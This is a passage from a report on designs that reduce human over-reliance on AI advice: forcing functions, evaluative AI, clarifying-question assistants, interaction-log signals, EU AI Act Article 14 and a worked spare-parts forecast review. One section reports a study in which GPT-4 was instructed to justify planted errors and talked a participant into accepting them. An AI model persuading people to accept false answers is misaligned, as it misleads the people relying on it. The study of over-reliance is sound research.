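Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, require the user to stop or answer a question before continuing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces its use with AI advice to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In that experiment, forcing people to engage with the advice reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best.

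The simplest interface change is a pause. In one of their experiments on science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could make a final decision. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" had no clear benefit. A planner with 300 orders to review would spend 50 minutes waiting if the ten-second pause applied to all of them.

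Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts on 214 people who reviewed a language model's plan for a writing task and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth received no prompt.

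People who identified assumptions accepted the flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Doing both exercises wasn't significantly better than doing neither. Participants nevertheless found the what-if question more helpful.

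The abstract concludes that identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but the evidence for this is weak. After the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the assumptions group's odds of judging the work correctly were less than half those of the group with no prompt. In the unadjusted figures, the assumptions group did better. Such a large reversal is surprising when people didn't choose their own group, and the paper doesn't resolve it. More people also seem to have dropped out of the assumptions group, and those who stayed may have been more patient. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 45 finished in the assumptions group and 60 in the group with no prompt.

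The result for what-if questions doesn't apply directly to planning assistants such as Microsoft's. The participants had to imagine the consequences of a change themselves, whereas a planner who asks a what-if question gets an answer from a solver.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems stop recommending answers. In his approach, called evaluative AI, people choose which hypotheses to examine, and the system presents evidence for and against each one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, but notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

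Suppose a planner suspects that orders for a part have fallen because a large garage chain has switched suppliers. The assistant could report that the chain hasn't ordered for six weeks, which supports her idea, and that orders from other garages fell by the same proportion, which counts against it. She could then ask for the evidence on another possible cause, such as a mild winter. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the approach to several models that draw on different sources and debate the hypotheses. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't include an experiment.

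*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared exploring evidence without a recommendation with receiving one, in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in 16 words. Four groups had help from GPT-4 output prepared in advance, which was right 70% of the time. One of these groups explored evidence without a recommendation, while the other three got a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group had no AI.

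Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. The designs did differ in how much evidence people required before deciding that a theme was present. Let $H$ be the share of real themes that a person reports and $F$ the share of absent themes that she reports by mistake. Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell them apart, $d'$, from her threshold, $c$:

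$$d' = Z(H)-Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)].$$

Here, $Z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A threshold of zero is neutral, and a higher one means the person requires more evidence. The threshold was about 1.16 without AI. It was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. When the AI gave no recommendation, the threshold wasn't significantly different from the one without AI.

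For someone with a $d'$ of 1, lowering the threshold from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes she reports from 25% to 37% and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%. Similarly, a planner with a lower threshold would respond to more real changes in demand but also to more random ones.

The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't necessarily worse, because people without AI were far more cautious than neutral. If missing a real rise in demand stops a factory while a false alarm costs a few days' storage, a planner should be willing to act on less evidence. Benk and Miller's stronger point is that an accuracy score can hide a change in the kinds of mistakes people make.

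They also report that experts were as susceptible as novices, but these "experts" were online participants who knew more about such puzzles. The experiment also involved no conversation. The loan experiment came closer to conversation by using scripted prompts for participants to check the facts behind their own decisions, but these prompts didn't significantly improve accuracy.

### Clarifying questions before the calculation

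An assistant can also prevent mistakes by asking for missing information before it computes anything. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) built one for small-business managers who need an ordering policy. A language model fills in a table of 12 items, such as delivery time, the cost of holding stock, and whether customers wait when a product is out of stock, and asks about every gap and contradiction. When the table is complete, other software computes the policy and a language model explains it.

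In one example, the manager of a bicycle repair shop first describes unmet demand as lost sales, then as a mixture of lost sales and orders that customers wait for. The assistant points out the conflict and asks the manager to choose. GPT-4o, working alone on the same problem, advised waiting until the total stock on hand and on order fell to 89 units, then ordering enough to bring that total up to 80. It had already acknowledged that the shop could hold no more than 80.

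Across 70 simulated inventory problems, the assistant's policies cost 32.1% less on average than those GPT-4o worked out alone after its own conversation with the user, and they were cheaper in 68 of the problems.

The questions don't seem to explain this saving. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the correct figures directly, its policies were no better, and the assistant's policies still cost 33.4% less. Duan and colleagues therefore credit the optimization software. To measure the value of the questions, they would need to compare the assistant with a version that uses the same software but fills any gaps with guesses.

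The reported saving was also larger when deliveries took longer, at 33.8% for a seven-day delivery time and 26.8% for one day. These averages come from only 11 and 15 problems with widely varying results, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A small language model simulated all the users, after the researchers trained it on 1,184 replies from 66 people who had played the role of a store manager. The test therefore shows that the software can collect the information it needs from vague answers, but not whether a busy manager would put up with about nine rounds of questions, as in the bicycle shop example, or notice a wrong entry in the table. The table does give her something specific to check, such as "delivery time: 5 days", before the calculation begins.

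### Signs of over-reliance in interaction logs

Software might also detect over-reliance from how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people recruited at two universities. The participants used GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in GPT-4's answers and told it to justify those errors. They measured over-reliance mainly by how many of the errors ended up in participants' work.

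| More over-reliance | Less over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Copied long passages five or six times a minute without editing | Copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Returned to the model's answer for each item | Read the answer once, then worked independently |
| Scrolled quickly and pasted whole blocks | Made small corrections in specific places |
| Hesitated, questioned the model, then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |
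| No matching pattern | Read the task carefully before starting |

Several people in the last group said they had a rough answer in mind before consulting the model. Those who hesitated were in a similar position to the consultants who challenged GPT-4. One described discussing a disagreement with the model until "it convinced me". This pattern came from only nine participants, who responded to their doubts by talking more with the model instead of checking elsewhere.

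The copying pattern is less informative than it looks because someone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors, so the behaviour overlaps with how the researchers measured over-reliance. The patterns are correlations, and someone short of time might behave the same way as someone who trusts the model too much. Liu and colleagues didn't have enough data to build a system that predicts over-reliance.

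They suggest using the patterns to trigger help, such as highlighting names and numbers in pasted text or recommending other sources when a user keeps asking similar questions. They haven't tested these ideas. A planning tool could look for more direct signs of over-trust, such as a planner who approves a large change within seconds without opening any records. The tool would need to compare those approvals with later sales, because an experienced planner may approve quickly for good reasons.

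### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law treats over-reliance partly as a design problem. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

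The Act's high-risk category includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices that use AI. An assistant that forecasts demand for spare parts would normally fall outside it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the latest version of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

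Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even after a course on using AI. Benk and Miller cite Langer and colleagues' argument that oversight works only if people make decisions in a way that reliably detects errors. A company can test this by inserting known errors and counting how many its staff catch.

### A forecast review for one spare part

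Parts of these designs can be combined for the planner in the carmaker's spare-parts division who doubted a sensor forecast. The figures here are invented. The forecasting system predicts sales of 600 sensors next month, up from 500 this month.

The screen shows past sales but hides the forecast until the planner enters her own figure and a reason. She enters 530 because more cars are reaching the age at which the sensor fails. The software doesn't pass her figure to the language model, which might otherwise repeat it back to her.

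**The computed result and its assumptions.** The screen now shows 600, with a short list of assumptions that the software has taken from the forecasting system. The forecast uses sales up to last Friday, includes the rising number of older cars, and treats all recent orders as normal demand. She can correct any item and have the system recompute the forecast.

The two figures, 530 and 600, differ by more than 10%, so the assistant shows the best evidence against each. The number of cars of the right age has risen faster than she assumed, which counts against 530. One dealer placed an unusually large order for 60 sensors this month, which counts against 600.

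The planner checks the order outside the chat, in a record that opens beside the forecast. The record confirms the 60 sensors but doesn't explain them, so she phones the dealer, who was stocking up before moving to a new warehouse and won't need more next month. She marks the order as a one-off, and the forecasting system recomputes the forecast as 545.

The planner approves 545 sensors and records her reason. The software saves her first estimate, both forecasts, the evidence she opened and her final figure, and adds actual sales when they arrive. If the carmaker sells 550 sensors, the original forecast was off by 50, her first estimate by 20 and her final figure by 5.

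With enough of these records, the company could adapt RAIR and RSR to numerical forecasts. It could count the system as right when the original forecast was closer to sales than the planner's first estimate, and count her as switching when she moved more than halfway towards that forecast. In this case her first estimate was closer and she moved only 15 of the 70 units towards the forecast, so she correctly kept to her own judgement.

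| Step | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate first | Physicians did about equally well overall whether they or the model answered first | That it protects planners from bad forecasts |
| Result and assumptions | Telling people which inputs an algorithm used reduced their prediction errors; the assistant built by Duan and colleagues completed its table with simulated users | That planners notice wrong assumptions |
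| Contrary evidence | Counter-arguments reduced over-reliance when Srinivasan and Thomason showed them to people with high trust | Using a 10% difference as the trigger |
| Outside check | Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues | The benefit of phoning a dealer |
| Logged decision | Penda's software recorded clinicians' decisions and the model's comments | That reviewing the log improves later forecasts |

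Nobody has tested the five steps together, and their benefits may not add together. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, using two prompts together had no clear benefit over using neither. Going through all five steps also takes time. A company with 6,000 parts in 90 countries could have up to 540,000 forecasts, so it would have to reserve the full review for cases such as expensive parts or unusually large changes.

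Randomly splitting those cases, as for Penda-style warnings, would show whether the extra steps reduce forecast errors, shortages and surpluses enough to justify the planners' time.
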